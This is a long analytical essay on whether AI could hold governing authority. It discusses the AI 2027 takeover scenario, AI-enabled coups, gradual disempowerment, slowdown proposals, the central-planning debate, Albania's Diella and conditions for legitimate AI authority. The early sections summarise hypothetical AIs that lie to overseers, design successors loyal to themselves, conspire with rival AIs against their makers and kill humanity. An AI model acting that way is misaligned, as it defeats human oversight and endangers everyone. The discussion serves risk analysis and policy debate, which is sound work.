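| October 2027 | The committee keeps Agent-4 running after superficial fixes | The chance to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 |
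| November 2027 | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more independence, and the president rejects a Chinese offer to pause | A part in lobbying and military research |
| December 2027 | Senior politicians and officers start consulting Agent-5 for hours a day | Their trust, and knowledge of what the government is doing |
| 2028 | Commanders take people out of military decisions to keep up with China | Weapons, and factories that build robots |
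| 2029 | Both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1 | Power over both countries, with no rival |
| Early 2030 | Governments let the robot factories expand into areas where people live | The last land that people controlled |

Consensus-1 embodies a bargain between America's and China's AIs, although it is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Neither AI is loyal to its makers or wants to fight the other. At first, diseases disappear, everyone has a luxurious income, and leaders still appear to lead. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

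In AI 2027, officials rely on Agent-5 because its advice is better than anyone else's and every refusal seems to risk losing to China. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A shorter account of the scenario adds that the people choosing whether to slow down would lose much of their own power if they did.

### The other ending

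The second ending of AI 2027 begins when the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so only two votes separate it from the first. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, and researchers question copies separately. The copies contradict one another, which exposes their lies, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, so although its aims are still wrong, it can't plot without someone noticing. It makes AI research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the company's lead, the president makes five rival American firms sell the company most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. Researchers use Safer-1 to learn how to train honest successors, and a superintelligence that actually obeys the committee arrives in April 2028.

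Consensus-1 appears in this ending too. The Chinese AI secretly betrays its government, and the two AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement even against later human orders. In 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese Communist Party without bloodshed, and most geopolitical conflicts end in America's favour. Poverty disappears, and nearly all government revenue comes from AI companies, as in a rentier state.

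People survive, but the committee, which by now has 10 to 20 executives and officials, holds ultimate power. The scenario leaves open whether they share it with Congress or keep it for good. Even though alignment has succeeded, everyone else depends on the goodwill of a group that nobody elected to rule the world. The scenario recommends neither ending, and the same team later proposed Plan A instead.

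### Coups that need few accomplices

A small group could also seize power on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, mainly argues that a would-be dictator has always needed many people's help, and that AI workers could replace those people. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops' officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

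Suppose a plot requires 500 people to keep quiet, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. If AIs replace all but five of the plotters, that chance rises to 95 per cent.

The AIs' loyalty to the plotters could be open, unlike the secret loyalties that Forethought also describes. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AIs obey presidential orders. A leader could also deny opponents the best AI systems, and so get far better strategic advice than they do. After taking power, the new ruler wouldn't need to share it with supporters, because AIs could replace them too.

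As under Plan A, military AIs could refuse unlawful orders, and because copies of a model behave alike, they could all refuse at once. AI 2027 also suggests teaching military AIs to stay out of real constitutional crises and let human soldiers handle them. In its second ending, committee members can read the records of one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any of them to plot with the AI's help. All these safeguards fail if the leader controls how the AI is trained.

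A reader of Forethought's work points out that an attempted coup could also let a misaligned AI take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize control and couldn't easily use people to monitor it. If the AI then handed power to them, that would at least be a sign that its alignment had worked.

### Whether people could still set the rules

One objection is that people without jobs could still have influence, because they could own shares in AI companies and vote in elections. Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about shares with an example from Beren Millidge. English landowners were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that existing owners can fall behind when an economy changes quickly, though many landed families stayed rich and influential for generations.

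The political influence of pensioners is a better reason to doubt the argument. They do little paid work and armies don't recruit them, yet politicians court them because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who care about them and expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether elections can protect people when the state needs nobody's work.

If people's leverage is going to shrink, the best time to write rules is while they still have it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may own, and taxing its earnings. They expect such measures to delay the process at most, because a country that adopted them on its own would tend to fall behind the others. They also admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping it.

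### Whether rival AIs would help

AI 2027 assumes that one American company, OpenBrain, is well ahead of the others. The AI Futures Project later dropped that assumption in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, where two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. In one reader's account of that scenario, a treaty limits one AI to a quarter of the resources of space and another to half, and people can trade in the rest.

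Competition among AIs might leave people with something, but only if the AIs agreed to it. In both endings of AI 2027, an AI conspires with a rival country's AI against its own makers. Competition reliably protects people only if at least one of the AIs is on people's side and powerful enough to affect the outcome.

### Long chains of events

Detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are. If seven things all have to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 21 per cent. This is a good reason not to treat AI 2027 as a prediction of exactly what will happen. It doesn't show that loss of control is unlikely, because that could happen in other ways. If there were five independent routes to loss of control, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 41 per cent.

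Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on one particular sequence of events, but it has a different weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. The loss of influence might interrupt that progress, for example if mass unemployment led voters to restrict AI while they still could.

The theory is also hard to test because it allows for a long period in which nearly everyone is better off. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of output that goes to labour, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Labour's share would be especially useful because it has been stable for so long. If it fell steadily while the economy boomed, people would be losing one of their main sources of influence, though not necessarily their political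 power.

### Proposals to forbid superintelligence or slow it down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They say developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what goals the systems end up with. They expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use up resources people need to live, and that humanity would get no second attempt. They want an international treaty to stop the work, with close monitoring of advanced AI chips.

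The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, made a less absolute demand in October 2025. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants developers to slow down but not to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that safety work needs time to catch up with what AI can do. Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* attributes his position to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months,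 according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, the companies would agree, with help from governments, on safety standards that limit the pace of development. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*). Anthropic has committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk said he agreed with Amodei. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). There he also rejected the idea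 that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, since the danger depends on how people build and govern it.

These proposals guard better against AI seizing authority than against authority gradually passing to it. Extra time for alignment would help prevent a system like Agent-4, but perfectly obedient AIs could still take over the jobs that give people influence. Even a ban on superintelligence might not prevent that, because an AI only has to be cheaper and better than most workers to replace them.

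### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay, saying that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He then phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". According to Mint's *Trump doubles down on AI push, speaks to Nvidia CEO*, he said that America had to beat China, that critics might be serving China or his political opponents, and that data centres make people and states wealthy. He also accepted that some guardrails were possible and people should proceed prudently.

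China is his most serious reason. If America is only months ahead, delaying for a year on its own would more than use up its lead. This is why Amodei's plan includes an agreement with authoritarian countries, though that is also the plan's hardest step. Calling the danger a hoax is less persuasive, because it doesn't explain why an AI like Agent-4 couldn't exist or why the state would keep serving people it no longer needed.

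Huang told companies to run as fast as they could, according to Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*. He saw no need for new regulation and said companies should hold back any product until they were sure it was safe. He considers the choice between speed and safety false, but he praised the courage of an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the dangers, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* reports. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, describes him challenging Amodei in person and leading a push to rename AI "super intelligence".

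A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, though that doesn't make Huang wrong. His remedy would work against a product that becomes dangerous once customers have it. It wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. It also wouldn't prevent most of Agent-4's gain in power, which happens before OpenBrain sells it to anyone.

Other critics doubt the motives for a slowdown, or its chances. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation but doesn't want the leading AI companies to negotiate limits that protect their own position. The investor Gene Munster compares the likely effect to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195, because each company gains by continuing while the others hold back. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* reports both views. Outside evaluators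 would help with Dorsey's worry if they answered to the public rather than the companies. Munster's worry is a reason for binding rules, which America doesn't seem close to adopting. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, finds Congress divided and thinks major legislation unlikely until after a serious incident, but gradual disempowerment might never produce one.

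## Whether a central intelligence could know enough to run an economy

However an AI came to hold authority, it would still have to run the economy. Economists have argued for a century about whether any central authority can do that well, and many concluded that none can. But they were thinking of human officials with paper records, so some of their reasons may not apply to a superintelligence.

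### The calculation debate

The argument began with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), in which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a state that owned all the factories could not use them rationally. People might still swap the goods they received, such as cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods could have prices. But nobody would buy or sell machines, coal or land, so these would have none. Suppose the state could get more power either by damming a river or by extending a mine. A private company would add up the cost of the cement, turbines and labour for each project, using prices that reflect what other buyers would pay. The state would know the quantities but have no common unit for adding them up.

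The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. In his scheme, a planning board sets prices for goods such as steel and tells managers to produce as cheaply as they can at those prices. The board raises the price of steel if managers order more than the mills make, and lowers it if steel piles up. In the 1960s Lange added that a computer could solve the equations for prices almost at once, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age.

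Hayek (1945) objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody ever has all the facts that go into a planner's equations. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Statistics can't convey such knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Prices convey part of it. When a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less, without needing to know why.

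Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe an older history of the debate, in which Lange won, and a newer one, in which he and his opponents were discussing different problems. Lange wanted to find an equilibrium with tastes and technology fixed, while his opponents wanted to know how an economy adjusts when they change. On the newer reading, faster computers make no difference, because planners couldn't write down the equations. A superintelligence would need to do the arithmetic, get the information and deal with people who had reasons to mislead it, and its advantage over human planners would be much larger in some of these tasks than in others.

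### The arithmetic

A balanced plan specifies how much of everything an economy must make so that people get a chosen list of final goods. Suppose people want 100 tonnes of steel. Each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel in mining equipment. The 100 tonnes of steel need 50 of coal, which need another 5 of steel, which need another 2.5 of coal, and so on. The totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal. In general,

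x = d + Ax

where d is the list of final goods, x is the total output of each product, and A is a table of coefficients that give the amount of one product needed to make a unit of another. A computer starts with x = d and keeps putting its latest answer into the right-hand side.

If an economy has a million products and each takes 100 inputs, the matrix A has 100 million nonzero coefficients. A hundred passes through them require about 10 billion multiplications and as many additions, which a laptop can do in seconds. A hundred passes should be plenty, because even if each removed only a fifth of the remaining error, less than a billionth of the original error would be left.

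Cottrell and Cockshott made a similar calculation for 10 million products, the estimated number in the Soviet economy. Solving the equations exactly by the standard method would have taken a supercomputer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. Approximating the solution in twenty passes, skipping the zeros in the table, would have taken it 17 minutes. Soviet planners never had anything like this. Their first model of the kind, built in 1960, distinguished only 157 products. The failure of Soviet planning is therefore weak evidence about what computers could do, though better evidence about incentives.

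Somebody still has to choose the list of final goods and decide who gets them. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) calculate how long a computer would need to share out goods among people with different tastes. A good's value to a person can depend on what else the person has, as a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. Without that dependence, the 500 fastest supercomputers of 2013 could together have shared out 80,000 goods among six billion people in 0.006 seconds. When Cwik and Engelhardt include every possible pair of goods, and raise the numbers to 373 million goods and 8.2 billion buyers, a machine that does a billion billion operations a second would need about 109,000 years.

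Nearly all that time is spent on pairs of unrelated goods, such as a particular snow shovel and a particular violin string. If each good affected the value of only 100 others, the same method would take about 11 days. If each buyer were also interested in only 10,000 goods, it would take less than a minute. So a superintelligence, or even a well-equipped ministry, could probably do the arithmetic.

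Cottrell and Cockshott would avoid most of this calculation by letting shoppers' choices guide production. In their scheme, workers earn certificates for hours worked, and shops adjust prices until supply matches demand. If a coat that took ten hours of labour sells for twelve hours' worth of certificates, the planners make more coats. Cwik and Engelhardt point out that this abandons central planning of consumer goods.

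### Choices that come in whole units

Real plans also include all-or-nothing choices, such as where to build a port, and 50 possible projects can be combined in about a million billion ways. Many such problems are NP-hard, which means that a method that quickly solved every case of one of them could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems, including the logic puzzle 3-SAT.

Until October 2026, opponents of central planning could cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the logic puzzle 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. That month OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by AI. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a method that takes less than exponential time. Any argument that planning must take exponential time because 3-SAT does has therefore lost its support. Large plans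 may still take too long to compute. If a problem with n choices took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, the time would grow more slowly than an exponential, but a problem with a thousand choices would still take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 51,000 years. Whether a truly fast method exists depends on P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

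Computational difficulty is a poor argument for markets over central planning. Finding the best possible market outcome is NP-hard under some assumptions about what consumers want, and buyers and sellers can't quickly solve a problem that no computer can. Like planners, they would have to settle for a good answer instead of the best one.

### What could reach the centre

Hayek's objection is harder to overcome than the difficulty of the calculations, but AI has weakened it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI turns local knowledge into transferable data and lets a central office take in far more of it.

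In a bakery, sensors can measure the oven's temperature and how much flour is left, and sales records can show which loaves go stale. An AI assistant that talks to the baker all day could add that the last delivery of flour was damp, or that the school fair is on Saturday. Hayek thought this sort of knowledge could be used only if the decision was left to the baker or made with her active help.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a firm with N shops, each with its own manager, and a headquarters that can coordinate K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of its ordinary value that she could realise without headquarters. If headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge, and the shops are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

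λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 shops and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed 2.4 if headquarters can coordinate only 50 shops, but only 1.2 if it can coordinate all of them. If the managers' knowledge can't be passed on to headquarters, the model implies Hayek's answer, that the managers should own the shops.

Some companies have already centralised decisions. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores by satellite from 1987, and its head office decided what each would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

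Large retailers such as Walmart plan centrally, but they do so inside a market. Walmart knows what a lorry is worth because other firms bid for lorries. Mises made the same point in 1920 about publicly owned firms, arguing that they could keep sensible accounts only because private trade surrounded them. The retailers are good evidence that central management can reach further than Hayek expected, but they give little reason to think it could replace every market.

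Knowledge can also move away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb replies that much unwritten know-how sits at headquarters, for example in marketing and supply chains. An independent restaurant with a good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm supports conclusions about whole economies. Which way knowledge moves probably depends on who has the strongest AI and how much is gained by coordinating.

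Some knowledge may never reach the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give physical skill, rare cases with little data and very unusual tastes as examples, though they expect the list to shrink as AI improves. Other knowledge doesn't exist until people compete, which is a harder problem. Hayek observed that firms with the same equipment can have very different costs, depending on how hard their managers work to keep costs down. A baker may not find out how cheaply she can make a loaf until a rival opens across the street. A superintelligence could estimate the figure from other bakeries, or open the rival bakery itself, but then it would be using competition to find out.

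A central intelligence would probably use prices too. Hayek accepted that even a single mind with all the data would need a number for each scarce resource, because otherwise it would have to recalculate the whole economy for every small change. A central intelligence might well calculate those numbers without anyone owning or selling anything, which Mises had thought impossible.

### Why people would mislead a planner

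Suppose a manager can make 1,000 pumps from 100 tonnes of steel. If she says so, the planner will expect 1,000 pumps, and she will be in trouble if a machine breaks. She is safer saying that she needs 120 tonnes to make 800. If every pump factory does the same and the planner wants eight million pumps, it will set aside 1.2 million tonnes of steel when 800,000 would be enough. The plan will waste a third of the steel even though the planner's calculation is correct.

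A planner's own rules can encourage waste. In a foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalls that Soviet planners set a firm's profit as a percentage of its costs, so it earned more by spending more. Hayek objected to Lange's scheme partly because it would need a great many inspectors to check managers' figures.

AI could check what factory managers report to a central planner. Meters and cameras would show how much steel went into each pump, and a comparison with similar factories would expose most exaggeration. But a manager who expects a good year to raise next year's target can work more slowly without lying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also implies that a manager who doesn't own her shop gains less by learning what the neighbourhood likes, so there may be less local knowledge for the AI to collect.

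If well-aligned AIs ran the factories, most of these problems would disappear in production, but households could still exaggerate how badly they needed a larger flat. A planner could avoid some of the losses that private information causes in voluntary bargaining, but only because people could not refuse its terms.

### When people respond to the plan

People also change what they do when they learn what the planner expects. Suppose drivers can enter a city by a main road or a bypass. If the planner forecasts that 20 per cent of drivers will take the bypass, 80 per cent take it because they expect it to be clear. If the forecast is 80 per cent, only 20 per cent take it. A forecast of 50 per cent comes true. A planner that understands how people react can therefore sometimes find a forecast that stays correct after everyone has heard it.

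Predicting people's behavior doesn't work when they gain by proving the planner wrong. If a tax office announces that it will inspect firms in the north, evaders will move their money south. Its best plan is to inspect at random, and then it can predict how many cheats it will catch but not which ones. Past data may also be misleading. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in economic records can break down once a government bases its policy on them, because the patterns came from people who were responding to a different policy.

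An economy full of AI agents could be harder to predict than one full of people. Agents could change their strategies within seconds of an announcement, while trying to anticipate both the planner and one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the machines would increase the number of situations any planner has to account for. If the planner had a tenth of the economy's computing power and independent agents had the rest, it couldn't simulate them all in full before they acted. It would have to use shortcuts, which tend to predict averages more reliably than sudden chain reactions such as the flash crash of 2010. The planner could avoid this problem by controlling every agent, but then households would have no agents of their own.

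Much of this difficulty comes from trying to plan everything. A superintelligence that managed only electricity and water, for example, could leave most other things to markets, and far fewer people would have a reason to outwit it.

### Complete information and conflicting aims

Even if a superintelligence knew every relevant fact, it would still need to know what to aim for. Mises admitted that prices leave some things out. For example, someone planning a waterworks can count the tourists it would drive away, but not the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil. He didn't think this was a serious problem, because people can weigh such things directly. Although one person can do this, the members of a society may disagree about how much each thing matters.

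Suppose a valley can afford only one of three projects, and three groups of equal size rank them as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Flood wall | Hospital wing | Saving the waterfall |
| Townspeople | Hospital wing | Saving the waterfall | Flood wall |
| Villagers | Saving the waterfall | Flood wall | Hospital wing |

Suppose two groups out of three prefer a flood wall to a hospital wing, two prefer the hospital wing to a waterfall, and two prefer the waterfall to the flood wall. Whichever project an AI chose, a majority would prefer a different one, even if the AI knew everyone's wishes exactly.

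In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society. He required that if everyone prefers A to B, society does too, and that society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to follow one particular person's ranking, no matter what everybody else wants.

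Democracy is still possible under the theorem because practical voting systems give up one of its conditions. If people award points to each option, for example, adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two. The theorem also doesn't apply if the rule can take into account how strongly people feel, which a superintelligence might be able to measure.

However much a central planner knew, somebody would have to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Suppose a reservoir would bring 1,000 farmers £300 each and cost 50 villagers £5,000 each. The gains add up to £300,000 and the losses to £250,000, so a planner who counts every pound equally would build it. If the villagers are poorer and the planner counts each pound they lose twice, the losses come to £500,000 and the planner would not build it. A brain scan might show how upset each villager was, but not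 how much weight the planner should give to that. Predicting what everyone would want after long reflection would settle the matter only if reflection led them to agree.

Conflicts between present and future people raise the same problem. Cottrell and Cockshott describe a British government assessment of a tidal barrage across the Severn estuary. Critics attacked the assessment because its discount rate gave almost no value to the nearly free electricity the barrage would supply thirty years later. £1 million of electricity in thirty years is worth £552,000 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, but only £99,000 at 8 per cent. Cottrell and Cockshott defend central planning, but they think such questions call for judgement, and they would leave the broad division of work between investment, public services and private consumption to democratic politics.

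## Whether AI authority would be accepted, and could be taken back

Even if politicians settled what an AI should aim for, people would still have to accept its decisions, and they would need a way to remove it if it governed badly. A few governments and researchers have tried giving AI a part in public decisions, so there is some evidence about acceptance. Nobody has yet had to remove a powerful AI from office, so the best comparisons are with human institutions.

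### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions and put its digital seal on 36,000 documents, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. That month the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister. He said that it would manage and award all public tenders, and that they would then be completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

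The presidential decrees that appointed Albania's government gave Diella, the AI "virtual minister", no powers and made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency said officials had barely finished drafting the technical specifications, as El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by next autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

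Meanwhile prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella, because they suspect its managers of rigging tenders in return for bribes. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to do it. But an official that can't take bribes offers little protection if the people who program it can. Denisa Kele, who teaches IT in Tirana, warns that such a minister could become a well-disguised tool for abuse, as von Rechenberg reports in *Korruptionsbekämpfung per KI?*

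Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. In October 2026 a majority refused, ruling that the decrees laid down no general rules and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and found that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. The court also said that using a technological tool can't create, extend or transfer a public power. Two judges dissented, arguing that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, because a minister must be a human being who answers for decisions.

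The court also set conditions for any public use of AI. Officials remain responsible for whatever they do through it, and they must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

Diella is poor evidence about whether people would obey an AI, since it has apparently not yet awarded a contract. Rama's more recent remarks, made when he announced a second system, Gjoni, are more useful. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he said losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. He hoped that after a period of checking, people would come to believe that the winners deserved to win. Trust may well grow this way, but only if bidders can understand what they are checking.

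### Drafting law in the Emirates

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a system that would use AI to research, draft and evaluate laws. The Dubai Media Office said it would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, a figure that is still a target. According to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the system was in development in November 2026, and the government hoped to offer it to officials, legislators and lawyers in 2027. The AI would compare laws with court rulings, public services and citizens' opinions, look for gaps and propose drafts for specialists to review.

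A UAE government white paper describes the AI as an assistant to legislators and leaves people in charge at every critical point, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The government plans to go further with routine administration, where it wants to move half its work to AI agents within two years. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, gives the example of an agent that processes and issues business licences. Such an agent would make decisions rather than only advise, and she says applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a wrong or biased decision.

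If lawmaking really took 70 per cent less time, the 18-month bill on window shutters would pass in about five and a half months. If technology were changing ten times as fast as now, those months would bring as much change as four and a half years at today's pace, instead of 15. Any further saving would have to come from the time people spend reading, arguing and voting. The programme is weak evidence about public consent, because the country's rulers don't need voters' approval to adopt it.

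### An AI mediator

An experiment published in *Science* in 2024 came closer to testing whether people would accept AI authority. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and tried it with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate laws come from free discussion among equals.

In one experiment, members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the AI system revised it. People preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. A trial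 with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population had similar results.

The win was narrow, and the human mediators weren't professionals. None of the groups' agreements became law, so nobody had to live with a result they disliked. In a later essay, members of the same team considered whether AI mediation could let far more people deliberate without giving up careful discussion or political equality. It is reasonable to hope so, but the idea still needs testing on binding decisions.

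The experiment's results would also mean less if the mediator were superintelligent. The Habermas Machine chose statements by predicting what people would endorse. A much better predictor might find wording that landlords and tenants both approved because it hid what they disagreed about. Approval would then measure the machine's skill at winning it, and people would need another way to judge whether the terms were fair.

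### What the surveys asked

Survey answers about AI in government depend heavily on the question. In 2019 IE University in Spain asked Europeans whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25 per cent did. In 2021 it asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm, and 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of Britons and 60 per cent of Americans were against.

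The two surveys covered different countries, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But the question about seats also gave people a chance to complain about politicians, and an algorithm with a few seats can be outvoted. Neither question covered whether people could take the power back. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a lot since. A more useful question about a superintelligence with final authority would be whether people would obey a ruling against them that they could neither understand nor appeal.

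### Six conditions for authority

Rost asks what conditions an AI would have to meet to govern acceptably, regardless of what people said in surveys. The test case is a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Local and national governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, which lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. The table lists the six conditions, each with an existing institution that illustrates it.

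| Condition | Requirement | Existing institution | A superintelligence with a limited job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can follow and accept its reasons | Wisconsin judges may consult a software risk score but must decide the sentence themselves | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and can face sanctions | Central banks publish minutes and testify, and governments can replace their heads | Depends on technical progress |
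| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators had to leave office within six months | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Member states, courts and the European Parliament can check the European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | National parliaments can make the Commission review a draft law | Fails, but better institutions might help |
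| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Regulators added overlapping safeguards after the 2008 financial crisis | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The human institutions meet these conditions only partly. In 2012, for example, twelve national parliaments objected to a draft European law on the right to strike, enough to force a review for the first time. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said this was because it lacked political support among governments. Rost argues that such checks work at all because the people doing them can understand what they are checking. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can tell whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target.

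A superintelligence would lack legitimacy if people couldn't follow its reasoning even with full access to it. Rost expects that they couldn't, because an AI limited to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage. That seems too strong, since people can sometimes follow reasoning they couldn't have produced. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, but other experts could check Andrew Wiles's proof once he had found it. An AI might likewise devise a treaty that no diplomat would have thought of and still be able to explain the reason for each clause. Rost's objection is stronger when the case for a decision depends on a forecast that only the AI can make.

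It would be hard to judge the AI by its results instead, as people judge a harbour pilot. After it had governed for ten years, nobody would know what would have happened without it. It might also be able to influence the statistics people used to assess it.

The arrangement fails on non-domination because the AI is so much more capable than the people subject to it. A right to override the AI does little for people who can't tell when to use that right or can't make the AI obey. The arrangement fails on subsidiarity because the AI's job is likely to grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the last one well. In a pandemic, it might exceed its powers and save so many lives that nobody objected. Almost any problem can also be connected to its existing job. For example, a job enforcing a weapons treaty could extend to any factory able to make weapons. The arrangement fails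 on resilience because if a single AI stops working, so does everything that depends on it.

One objection is that Rost took the conditions from democratic theory, so an AI that nobody can understand was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same conditions give mixed results for human institutions, and that a failure may expose a gap in the theory as well as a fault in the AI. The reply is fair, but it leaves someone who cares only about good results with little reason to accept the verdict.

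### Whether other AIs could do the checking

If people can't check a superintelligence, other AIs might do it for them. Rost thinks several systems with different goals could reduce the risks of domination and of a single breakdown, though Rost's analysis covers only one AI. People would still need to know whether the AIs doing the checking were honest and competent, which is the same problem they had with the superintelligence.

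Auditors could still make a plan easier to check. One false figure in 10,000 pages is hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points to the page. People therefore don't have to trust an auditor who reports a fault they can verify, but they do have to trust one who reports finding no faults.

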